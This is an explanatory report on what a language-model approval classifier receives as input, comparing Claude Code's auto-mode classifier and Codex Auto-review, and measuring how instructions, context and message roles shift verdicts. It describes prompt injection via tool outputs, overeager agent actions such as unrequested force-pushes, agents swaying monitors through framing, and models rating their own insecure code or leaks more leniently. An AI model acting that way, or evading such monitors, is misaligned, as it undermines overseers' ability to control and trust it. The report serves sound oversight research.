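# What counts as the complete input to a language-model approval decision

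## What is a language-model approval decision, and when is a record of its input complete?

In a language-model approval decision, a language model's output allows or blocks an action that a person or another program has proposed. The action might be running a command on a computer, changing a company's code or paying an invoice. People used to make these decisions, and software now makes a growing number of them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks each tool call for irreversible or destructive effects. This is the default setting on four of Anthropic's subscription plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

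A model in this position is an approver, and its verdict is to approve, deny or escalate to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar three-way choice for a policy check between an agent and its tools. The check sends lawful but consequential actions to a human reviewer, and the system logs every decision, whether or not the action goes ahead.

Someone who later questions a verdict needs to see much more than the request that the approver judged. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a test of AI agents in simulated companies, includes a case in which an accounts-payable supervisor asks for approval of a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's files lowers it to 50,000. In one version of the case, the notice is already in force and the request should be denied, while in the other it takes effect later and the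 request should be approved. The benchmark has 155 such pairs in which the agent must look something up. In 115 of them, the user's messages are byte-for-byte identical, so a reviewer with a log of only those messages could not tell the two versions apart.

### What goes into the approver

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other short pieces of text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including its answer. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that assembles the prompt, runs the tools and stores the history.

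In an invented example, a language-model purchasing agent with access to a company's accounts proposes to pay a supplier's invoice of 48,000 euros. The harness passes the proposal to an approver, along with a good deal of other material.

| Part of the input | What it is | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing text at the head of the input | A description of the approver's task and of the three possible verdicts |
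| Operator instructions | The deploying company's own rules, often inside the system prompt | The payment policy |
| Earlier turns | Messages from before the request | A manager's message to hold payments to new accounts until someone has confirmed them |
| Retrieved documents | Texts that a search step found | The contract with the supplier |
| Tool outputs | Results of programs that the harness ran | A bank-details lookup, which returned an account that the company has never paid before |
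| Tool definitions | The name, description and parameters of each tool on offer | The definition of the lookup |
| Sampling settings | Parameters that govern the choice of output tokens | A temperature, set by the company or by the model's provider |

Together, the lookup and the manager's message imply that the payment should wait because the account is new. Suppose the approver approves it anyway, and two weeks later the supplier writes to ask where the money is.

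Real designs differ in what they include in the input. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes ACCORD, a method in which a second model checks an agent's code before it runs. The second model's prompt has four labelled blocks: the task, the agent's history so far, the code, and the sensitive functions the code would call. The model can also make read-only checks, and it keeps one chat for the whole task, so its earlier checks carry over into later ones. It returns approve or reject, but when the budget runs out, the system forces the decision to approve. The reason for such an approval is in the harness, so an auditor won't find it in the prompt.

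### Transcript, rendered input and record

When people speak of "the log" of a decision, they may mean any of three things.

The session transcript records everything that happened in a session, whether or not the approver received it. For the invoice, it would include the manager's message, every search, and pages of the contract that the harness never passed on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" in much the same sense, for the complete record of a test run, including tool calls and intermediate results.

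The rendered input is the exact sequence of tokens that the approver received for one decision, including role markers and tool definitions. It can be far shorter than the transcript. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tests a harness that keeps the full conversation in memory and builds a smaller view from it for each step of the model's work. If a similar harness had left the manager's message out of the approver's input, the transcript would still contain it, and an investigator with only the transcript would wrongly conclude that the approver had received the instruction and disregarded it.

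The rendered input can also contain text that the customer didn't write. Programs reach Anthropic's Claude models through an API, an interface to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a request includes tools, the API builds a system prompt from formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the customer's own system prompt and the tool configuration. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the API also removes the model's earlier reasoning from the history on some older models, even if the customer sent it back. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, it inserts notes on how many tokens remain. In these cases, even an exact copy of the customer's request differs from the rendered input.

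The record is whatever someone keeps after the decision, which may be the whole transcript, the whole rendered input, or one line with an invoice number and a verdict. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes a research tool that keeps an unusually full record: the system prompt, the complete context before each model call, the request as the harness sent it, and every tool definition and tool call. A researcher can then look up what the harness gave the agent instead of inferring it from the final answer. With a hosted model, even this record omits any changes made on the provider's side after the request leaves the researcher's machine.

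Transcripts also have gaps. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. The transcript may show two messages and two responses, but a reader usually cannot tell from it whether the payment service received the first instruction or acted on it. Jarmak proposes storing a stream of typed events (dispatched, acknowledged, result saved) and deriving the readable transcript from it.

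### The output as a function of its inputs

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, express a single model call as a function. Adapted to an approver, it is:

output = D(P(· | c), r)

P is the model with its weights, the numbers learned in training, and c is the rendered input. Given c, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and P(· | c) is the resulting list of probabilities. D is the decoder, the procedure that picks a token from the list, together with its settings. The decoder uses r, the state of the pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose numbers look random but are fully determined by its starting state. The equation holds in a fixed numerical environment, meaning the same hardware, numerical routines and grouping of requests on the server.

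Hydari and Iqbal use the agent's whole state where this report uses c, and they leave implicit the step that converts that state into tokens. For an approval decision, that step should have its own symbol because a manager's message can be lost there.

The best-known decoder setting is temperature, T. It acts on the scores z before they become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

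The tutorial gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at T = 1. The decoder lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random number to choose a token. A draw of 0.70 falls in the second stretch, so the agent escalates. At T = 0.5, with the same model, input and random number, the first token's probability rises to 0.869 and the agent looks up the order instead.

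Each chosen token joins the context before the model computes the next one, so a single different token can change everything after it. Two copies of a model will choose the same tokens from start to finish if they have the same weights, input, decoder, random state and computing environment. Commercial services often don't keep the environment the same, because a server may process one customer's request together with other people's, which can slightly change the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

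The formula's output is text, which the harness must then turn into a verdict. Hydari and Iqbal treat this parsing as a separate step and list parser rules, retries and fallback paths among the sources of variation. If the harness in the invoice case treated every malformed answer as an approval, that rule would be as much a part of the explanation for the payment as any sentence in the prompt.

### Complete for what purpose?

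Whether a record is complete depends on what someone wants to do with it.

A record is complete for reading if a person can see everything that the model received. The record must contain c in legible form, but it does not need the weights or the random state. In the invoice example, a reader could use such a record to determine whether the manager's message was in the prompt, but not to explain why the approver approved the invoice anyway.

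A decision can be repeated in a weaker or a stricter sense. In the weaker sense, a rerun has the same distribution of verdicts. If the approver had a seven in ten chance of approving the input, each rerun has that chance too. The investigator needs c, along with the same weights, the same decoder settings and an environment similar enough to make no difference. The stricter sense requires the same tokens, so the investigator also needs the random state and the exact environment. The weaker sense is more useful for most disputes because it can show whether an approval was typical or a fluke, although this takes many reruns.

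In either sense, the rerun has to start from the stored input. Restarting the whole session triggers a new document search and a new bank-details lookup, and if either returns something different, the model call happens under new conditions. The settings can also be a difficulty. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) used two auditor models whose interfaces did not accept a temperature from the caller, and its list of settings gives "provider default" for both.

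A record is complete for tracing if every piece of the input has a known origin. Suppose the approver's prompt contained the sentence "the new account has been confirmed". It is important to know whether the manager wrote that or it came from a supplier's PDF. The policy check in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes as one of its inputs whether an instruction came from the person the agent works for or from content the agent retrieved. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses "provenance" to mean the typed relations among the pieces of a run, not the pieces themselves. It also distinguishes influence from support. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it, so a record of what fed into a verdict does not show that the verdict had good grounds.

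In a worked example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent validates a vendor's invoice for $45,000. It retrieves version 2.3 of the payment procedure, last updated in January 2024, notes that the amount is under $50,000, and follows the standard route. *TRACE* places the root cause of the error in the procedure lookup and marks the problem as invisible to the agent. A person reading the same prompt would have much the same difficulty seeing it. To find the fault, an investigator has to trace where the procedure came from and check whether it was the right one.

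Records often pass one of these tests and fail another. If a record holds the full text of the approver's prompt but not the model version or settings, people can read the input but can't faithfully rerun the decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. The investigators need to know which model version was serving and which prompt templates and decoding settings were active, but in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. A record with the exact tokens, the model version and every setting allows a rerun, but if it doesn't show where each passage came from, nobody can tell the manager's sentence from the supplier's.

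Some records are unreadable by design. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) logs a hash of each prompt and each response, and by default stores no text. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes and doesn't contain the file's content. Someone who still has the original prompt can use the log to prove that the tool sent it, but the log alone is not enough to learn what the prompt contained.

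How a record is organised also matters. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave a language-model auditor 44 run records from a system that develops trading strategies, with the same files in two forms. When the files were arranged by stage of work and linked to each other, the auditor found all the requested evidence, and all 44 decisions replayed. When the files were unsorted, it found 43.2 percent of the evidence, and no decisions replayed.

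In that test, "replay" meant rerunning the checks around the model but taking the model's own proposal from the file, which is narrower than what repeating means here. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) similarly stores each model response under a hash of the entire request and reuses it when the same request recurs, instead of calling the model again. This approach is a sound way to show how a system got from an answer to an action, but it doesn't show whether the approver would approve the invoice again given the same input.

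### What the approver never received

The formula has no term for the state of the world, so a fact can affect a verdict only if some sign of it appears in c. For example, if the lookup returned the supplier's name next to a fraudster's account number, the approver's output would be the same as if the supplier really owned the new account.

Zhao and Lin tested this almost directly. For 27 of their tasks, they removed the evidence that decided whether an action was permitted but kept the tools and other business data. Each task had one version in which the missing evidence permitted the action and one in which it did not. Six models carried out the restricted action at almost the same rate in both versions (a difference of 0.8 percentage points).

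The missing evidence still had an effect. The models carried out the restricted action in 10.3 percent of runs without the evidence, compared with 3.5 percent when the company's records showed that permission was lacking. Most of that gap comes from four privacy tasks. Without them, it falls to 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the task, but an investigator still needs to know what was missing from the input as well as what was in it.

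An investigator therefore has to establish what the approver received separately from what was true. Anthropic makes the same distinction for tests of agents. An agent may end its transcript by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a record of the input can show whether an approval was reasonable given the material supplied, but the bank has to confirm whether the 48,000 euros went to the right owner. An investigator who already knows the bank's answer has to leave it out of the reconstructed input, or they will judge the approver on evidence that arrived two weeks late.

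Gaps with different causes can also look the same in the input. If the bank-details lookup failed and the harness passed nothing on, the rendered input may be identical to what it would have been if nobody had run the lookup. A reader can distinguish the two cases only by checking the session transcript.

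## What are today's approval models actually shown?

Two widely used programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have approvers, and both companies have published a good deal about what their approvers are shown. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex a month later. Neither company gives its approver the whole session, and the two leave out different things.

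### Claude Code auto mode

Most of the agent's actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness automatically allows file reads, searches, and commands that match a narrow rule the user has set. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because a person can review them later in version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests, file changes elsewhere on the machine, and the launch of subagents, which take on part of the task.

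For each of these actions, the harness fills in a fixed template. The template contains instructions for working out what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. Three slots hold the policy: which systems count as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The harness also adds the session, keeping the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removing the agent's prose, the short descriptions attached to its tool calls, and everything the tools returned.

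Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. It removes tool outputs to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent. A separate probe scans the outputs for such instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context, but the classifier is protected mainly because it never receives the outputs.

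The classifier's input doesn't always show where the agent got a piece of information. Suppose the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name. The agent may have found it in a query result or made it up, but the classifier's input is the same either way. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

Anthropic also tested showing the classifier other selections from the transcript. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to sway the classifier through its framing. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users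 had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and the overeager set contains only 52 cases, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### The same transcript under two instructions

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the final instruction is to err on the side of blocking, and the model answers with a single yes-or-no token. If the answer is to block, the classifier runs again on the same input, except that the final instruction is now to reason carefully before giving a verdict. The two stages form a natural experiment because their inputs differ only in that instruction. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of cases, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

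| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real traffic, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 calls, and the full system wrongly blocks about 40. Some of this improvement follows from the design. The second stage runs only on actions the first has flagged, so it can only lift blocks, which can reduce false blocks but also increase misses. How selectively it lifts them is more informative. Based on the table, the second stage reversed about 95 percent of the mistaken blocks, but only about 11 percent of the correct ones in the overeager set and 4 percent in the synthetic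 set.

The experiment introduced the new instruction and the room to reason together, so it can't separate their effects. It does show that the same transcript can get opposite verdicts within seconds. An investigator with the transcript but not the final instruction couldn't explain the difference.

The 17 percent figure amounts to about nine of the 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The 6.6 percent figure doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs.

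In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared copy of the code. In these cases the classifier's input included the relevant request, but the classifier interpreted it too broadly, so a fuller transcript might not have helped.

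### What Anthropic has added since spring

Extra context did help in a later test. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, including the state of the code repository, whether the repository was public, and rules for handling data. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

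The source of the added text may explain why it helped here and hurt in the earlier comparison. The agent's prose and the tool outputs came from the party under review or from files and web pages that an attacker might control, whereas the harness can check the state of a repository itself. But the two tests used different cases, and more than the context may have changed between versions, so this explanation is only plausible.

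According to Anthropic's current *Permission modes* documentation, the classifier now receives the user's messages, the tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that a project's developers write for the agent. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the repository's status and reports to the classifier whether such work exists. A customer can also use a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at a set point, to attach a note to a tool's result. The classifier reads the note as context from the application but still doesn't receive the result itself.

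Anthropic's list of contents applies only to classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends. In a growing number of sessions, Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the main model's requests, without separate classifier calls. If the server doesn't review a session, Claude Code falls back on sending its own classifier requests, which go to Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Two sessions with the same settings can therefore be reviewed differently, and customers could capture a classifier request on their own machine only when Claude Code sends one.

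### Codex Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Actions within those limits run without review. When Codex needs to cross them, it sends a request to a reviewer, a second Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the two agents are separate because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

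OpenAI illustrates the flow with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. OpenAI labels the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's setup. Still, the system allowed 9,993 of these actions and the reviewer had considered only 713 of them, so knowing that the system allowed an action doesn't establish that the reviewer considered it.

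According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact transcript and the exact request. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks to fill in missing context, but rarely does.

OpenAI publishes Codex's code, so the layout of the prompt for its reviewer, called "guardian" in the code, is public. *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* (Lin, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks Codex to find out why uploads to a website are failing and to retry if necessary. Codex runs an upload command, and the sandbox blocks it. The request sent to the reviewer contains the website's address, the protocol and the port, but doesn't mention an upload. The reviewer can learn the connection's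 purpose only from the tool call and its result, which appear in the transcript above the request.

Until Lin's change in April 2026, the harness replaced the entire transcript with a one-line omission notice if the user's messages alone exceeded their allotted space. The reviewer then had only the network address to judge. The harness now keeps a selection of numbered entries and notes that some are missing. OpenAI's original version of the reviewer, described in *Add guardian approval MVP*, already marked where the harness had shortened a long entry.

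OpenAI also lets the agent argue for its request to some extent. When Codex asks to cross the boundary, it can write a justification. A change Cunningham describes in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* keeps this text in the structured description of the action that the reviewer reads, but stops the harness from repeating it elsewhere in the prompt as background. Anthropic removes text of this kind altogether.

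| Material from the session | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Included | Included, within a length limit |
| Agent's visible messages | Removed | Included |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Removed | Removed |
| Tool calls | Included, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones included |
| Tool outputs | Removed | Relevant ones included |
| Agent's stated reason for the action | Removed | Included with the request |
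| Further facts | Repository status, from the harness | Occasional read-only checks by the reviewer |

OpenAI's choice lets the reviewer connect a request to the events that led to it, but also exposes the reviewer to outside text, which may be hostile. In tests on synthetic cases, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer denied 99.3 percent of prompt injections in three serious categories and 90.3 percent of overeager actions. They don't report results with tool outputs removed, and Anthropic's overeager cases are real, not synthetic, so these results can't show which selection is better.

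A direct comparison of the two products doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Without an approver, the rates were 0.09 percent on average for the Claude models and 19.03 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap came from the agents. OpenAI has also released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

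The programmer Simon Willison objects to this whole class of protection because its results can vary from run to run. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network access by fixed rules. Trębacz and colleagues partly concede this. They describe Auto-review as giving up determinism for flexibility and don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees.

### Inputs that are easy to overlook

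Both approvers also read text from outside the conversation, most of which is the policy. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* explains that organisations and individual developers can add their own rules to the classifier's in ordinary prose, and that Claude Code combines the entries from each source. A developer's exception can override an organisation's ordinary block rules, but not those the organisation has marked as absolute. A settings file can also contain a placeholder for Anthropic's built-in rules, which change between releases, so the same file can produce a different policy after an update. An investigator therefore needs the combined text that was in force at the time of the decision. Anthropic provides a command that prints the combined text.

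Codex similarly lets a company replace part of the reviewer's default policy. Users can write a local policy too, but the company's takes precedence. If a company hasn't set a policy, two of its employees could make the same request and have it judged under different rules.

Project instruction files are an easy part of the input to forget because people write them for the agent. A line in CLAUDE.md such as "never force push" also influences the classifier. Developers edit these files, so the version in the repository today may not be the one the classifier read last month.

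A user's override is also part of the input. When the Codex reviewer denies an action, the user can select it from a list and approve it for one retry. The harness then adds a marker to the reviewer's context recording that the user approved this exact action. The reviewer still applies the policy and can deny the action again. If it approves the retry, the marker may be the main difference between the two inputs, and an investigator without it would see the verdict change for no apparent reason.

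If the reviewer opens a file before approving a command, the file's contents become part of its input, even though the main agent may never have read them. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes reviewers as running in child sessions with their own identifiers, so an investigator would have to look there for a record of what the reviewer opened. By default, Codex keeps the reviewer's session transcripts in a folder on the user's machine.

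A single request to the reviewer may not contain the complete input. According to Vaughan, Codex used to resend the whole transcript for each review, but follow-up reviews now send only the entries added since the previous one, typically fewer than ten. The earlier entries remain in the reviewer's session, so an investigator has to combine the entries from successive requests in order. OpenAI is still changing the details. The November changes listed in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) include reusing the reviewer's history for some reviews and reserving space in its context for selected results.

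Delegation can make it unclear who wrote an instruction. When one Claude Code agent hands work to a subagent, its instruction appears in the subagent's session in place of the user's message. If the purchasing agent in the invoice example told a payments subagent that the new account had been confirmed, the subagent's approver would see this as a message from the user. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the agent delegates it, while it is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. The classifier also checks each of the subagent's actions, and reviews its work and final report before the first agent reads them.

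OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, part of the documentation for another agent harness, describes a similar case. Messages from other sessions carry the "user" role because model providers' formats require it, so OpenClaw puts a note before each one giving its source and making clear that it doesn't come from the user. With this label, both the model and anyone who later reads the transcript can distinguish these messages from the user's own.

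### Why the session transcript is both too much and too little

Anthropic's configuration page provides a real example of information that, like the manager's message, is in the session transcript but not in the approver's input. Suppose an agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, learns that it is, and then pushes confidential code there. The session transcript includes the command's output. But in requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives only the command, and it assumes that a repository is private unless something it can read indicates otherwise.

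The transcript also omits some of what the approver received. A log of the conversation need not include the classifier's template, the combined policy or the final instruction that separates the two stages. It may also lack the facts that the harness collected for the classifier and the files that a reviewer opened. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists user prompts, approval decisions and tool results among the events that Codex can log for security teams. These events help a team work out what happened in a session, but the team would still need the reviewer's own transcript to know what the reviewer had read.

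Sometimes there is no verdict to explain. Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier's response is unreadable or the server's check fails, but it omits blocks caused by unreadable responses from its list of recent denials. Codex similarly reports timeouts separately from denials, because a timeout is not evidence that the action was unsafe.

A usable record must therefore show whether the approver judged the action and, if so, what the harness passed on and what it withheld. If the session transcript still exists, the record only has to identify the withheld material, not copy it. Lin's numbered entries do this on a small scale. In the upload example, the reviewer receives entries 1, 8, 9 and 10, so a reader can tell that entries 2 through 7 are missing and look them up in the session.

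## How much do instructions, documents and tool outputs move the verdict?

An investigator who has the approver's input can test which parts could have changed the verdict by changing one part, leaving the rest alone and running the model again. A single changed verdict is weak evidence that the part mattered, because a hosted model can return different verdicts on the same input.

### Instructions

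Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured both kinds of change on the same 500 cases from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language-model judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. Yorke kept the prompts and both answers to each fixed, used one dated version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero as the judge, and varied only the instructions.

The instructions differed in three ways. The judge received either Arena-Hard's usual criteria, such as helpfulness and concision, or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before giving its verdict or returned only a label. In half the setups, it also received a sentence saying that the prompt came from a coding-assistance task. Yorke ran each of the eight combinations twice, and the default (usual criteria, reasoning, no added sentence) a third time.

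In each run the judge compared every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Each time it chose one of five labels, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Yorke scored the labels from −2 to 2 and averaged the two scores. A positive average counted as a win for the first model, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie.

When Yorke reran the default setup with nothing changed, 21.2 percent of the outcomes changed. This is its test-retest disagreement. Some of the changes that appear under new instructions are noise of the same kind, so Yorke subtracts the average of the two setups' test-retest disagreement and calls the remainder the excess:

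E = F(default, new) − ½ [F(default, default) + F(new, new)]

F(a, b) is the share of prompts whose outcome differs between a run of setup a and a run of setup b. The last two terms measure how often each setup's outcome differs between its own runs. For the label-only setup, the calculation is 41.6 − ½ (21.2 + 5.6) = 28.2 percentage points.

| Change from the default setup | Outcomes changed | New setup's own reruns | Excess (points) | Change in overall score |
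|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sentence added | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 | +0.47 |
| Accuracy first | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 | −0.49 |
| Label only | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 | −4.09 |
| Accuracy first and label only | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 | −3.96 |

If the instructions made no difference, both setups would give each prompt the same chances of a win, a tie and a loss, and the expected excess would be zero. Otherwise, the expected excess for a single prompt is ½ Σ (p_k − q_k)², where p_k and q_k are the probabilities of outcome k under the two setups.

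Suppose the approver in the invoice case approves the payment 70 percent of the time under one wording of the payment policy and every time under another, so the wording affects the verdict. Two runs under the first wording disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and two runs under the second never do, for an average of 21 percent. A run under the first and a run under the second disagree 30 percent of the time. The excess is 30 − 21 = 9 points, which reflects the effect of the wording. An investigator who compared only the 30 percent with the 42 percent might miss that effect, because rewording the policy changed the verdict less often than rerunning the first version.

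As the example shows, the excess also counts a gain in consistency as an effect. Yorke reports a stricter version that subtracts only the default setup's disagreement. It gives 20.5 points for the label-only setup, 5.7 for accuracy first and 2.1 for the coding sentence, though the 2.1 could be due to chance. Most of the coding sentence's effect came from the 247 mathematics prompts, for which the sentence was false.

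Nearly all of this is invisible in the overall scores. Arena-Hard is meant to rank models, so its users see a single score from 0 to 100. The default setup's three runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. Between the first two, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so most of the changes cancelled out. The accuracy-first criteria changed more than a quarter of the outcomes but moved the score by half a point. Similarly, a company could reword its payment policy, see the same approval rate, and not notice that its approver was now paying different invoices.

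In one of Yorke's cases, the prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples. One answer failed all three and the other passed them all. In an earlier round of tests in May, the default judge gave a decisive win to the failing answer, while the accuracy-first judge preferred the correct one. When Yorke repeated the default setup in August, its verdict also switched to the correct answer, so the difference in May may not have come from the instructions.

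The label-only setup also dropped several other instructions, including one to find and correct mistakes, so Yorke can't say how much of the effect came from the missing reasoning. Most of the changed outcomes became ties, and only 4 percent of all prompts switched from one winner to the other.

The label-only judge also repeated its own verdicts far more often than the default judge did, so a repeatable verdict can still depend heavily on the instructions. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, where they gave judges 48 wordings of one task. Lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 almost eliminated disagreement between repeated calls, but the estimated effect of the wording rose nearly fivefold. In close comparisons, the verdict could vary between calls under any wording at temperature 1, while at 0 each wording tended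 to produce the same verdict every time. If an investigator reruns an approval ten times and gets ten approvals, the verdict is stable for that exact prompt, but a slightly different prompt might have produced ten denials.

The judge in another experiment seems to have been much steadier. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used a model to label whether a chatbot ended up agreeing with a claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage. They then changed the judge's prompt, mainly the output format, to put the evidence and reasons before the verdict. The judge kept 275 of 299 verdicts, or 92 percent. They attribute the 24 changes to ambiguous conversations.

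But they don't report how many verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. Their 8 percent includes any such changes, so it is comparable to Yorke's 26.9 percent for the accuracy-first criteria, not to the 6.7-point excess. The new prompt's excess could be anywhere from zero to about 8 points, which includes Yorke's 6.7. The two judges clearly differ in how often their verdicts change, but they may be about equally sensitive to this kind of rewording.

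Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reduced the noise another way, by running each version of the prompt 20 times and comparing the majority verdicts. Two templates with the same meaning gave different majorities in a quarter of cases. The test covered only ten questions and two small OpenAI models, and the answers were deliberately close in quality.

### From comparing answers to approving actions

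Yorke, Feng and Yagubyan studied pairwise judging, in which a model picks the better of two answers. An approver judges one action against a set of rules, so the percentages they report may not apply to approval decisions.

Pairwise verdicts seem more fragile than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added to some answers irrelevant features that judges tend to like. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when the judge scored each answer separately. Yagubyan's results suggest one reason is that pairwise questions push judges to pick a winner even when they rate the answers almost equally. The judges' own scores for the two answers differed on average by less than 0.4 points out of 10.

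An approver's verdict may also change on a rerun when a request is a close call. When Yorke reran the default setup, the outcome changed for 43.4 percent of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties and about 5 percent of those it had scored as strong preferences. Close comparisons were common because Yorke had chosen two models of nearly equal strength. Yorke also cites an experiment by Ayyagari in which four judges changed between 0.13 and 9.7 percent of their verdicts on reruns at temperature zero.

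For an approver that mostly handles clear cases, 21.2 percent is therefore probably far too high. It may not be too high for the cases that people later dispute, since many of those will have been close. The label-only figure is even harder to apply to approval decisions, because it consists mostly of moves into ties. The closest equivalent to a tie is escalation to a person, and some approvers don't have that option. Yorke warns that anyone who uses a judge to classify single items needs to measure its disagreement separately.

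### Roles

A chat model's input is a series of turns, each marked as belonging to the user, the model itself (the "assistant") or a tool. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this marker affects how a model judges an action, including whether to approve a code change.

Khullar and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions in three setups. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's turn at the start of a new conversation. In the second, the same action appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single turn.

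In one test, the researchers planted instructions to write insecure code in the comments of code files, and kept only the cases in which the model followed them. They then asked the same model whether to approve the result. In one setting, moving the code from the user's turn to the model's own made approval five times as likely. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when a user presented it, and at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large shifts towards a harsher rating were five to ten times less common.

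The leniency mostly benefits bad work. Khullar and colleagues had models fix software faults and rate their own fixes, and used the software's tests to check whether the fixes worked. When the fixes appeared in the user's turn, models rated a working fix above a faulty one about 99 percent of the time. The rate fell to 92 percent when the fixes appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated the fix in the same turn. When another model had written the fixes, the rate stayed at 99 percent even if they appeared in the assistant's turn. A company that tests its approver only on examples the approver didn't write could therefore miss the problem.

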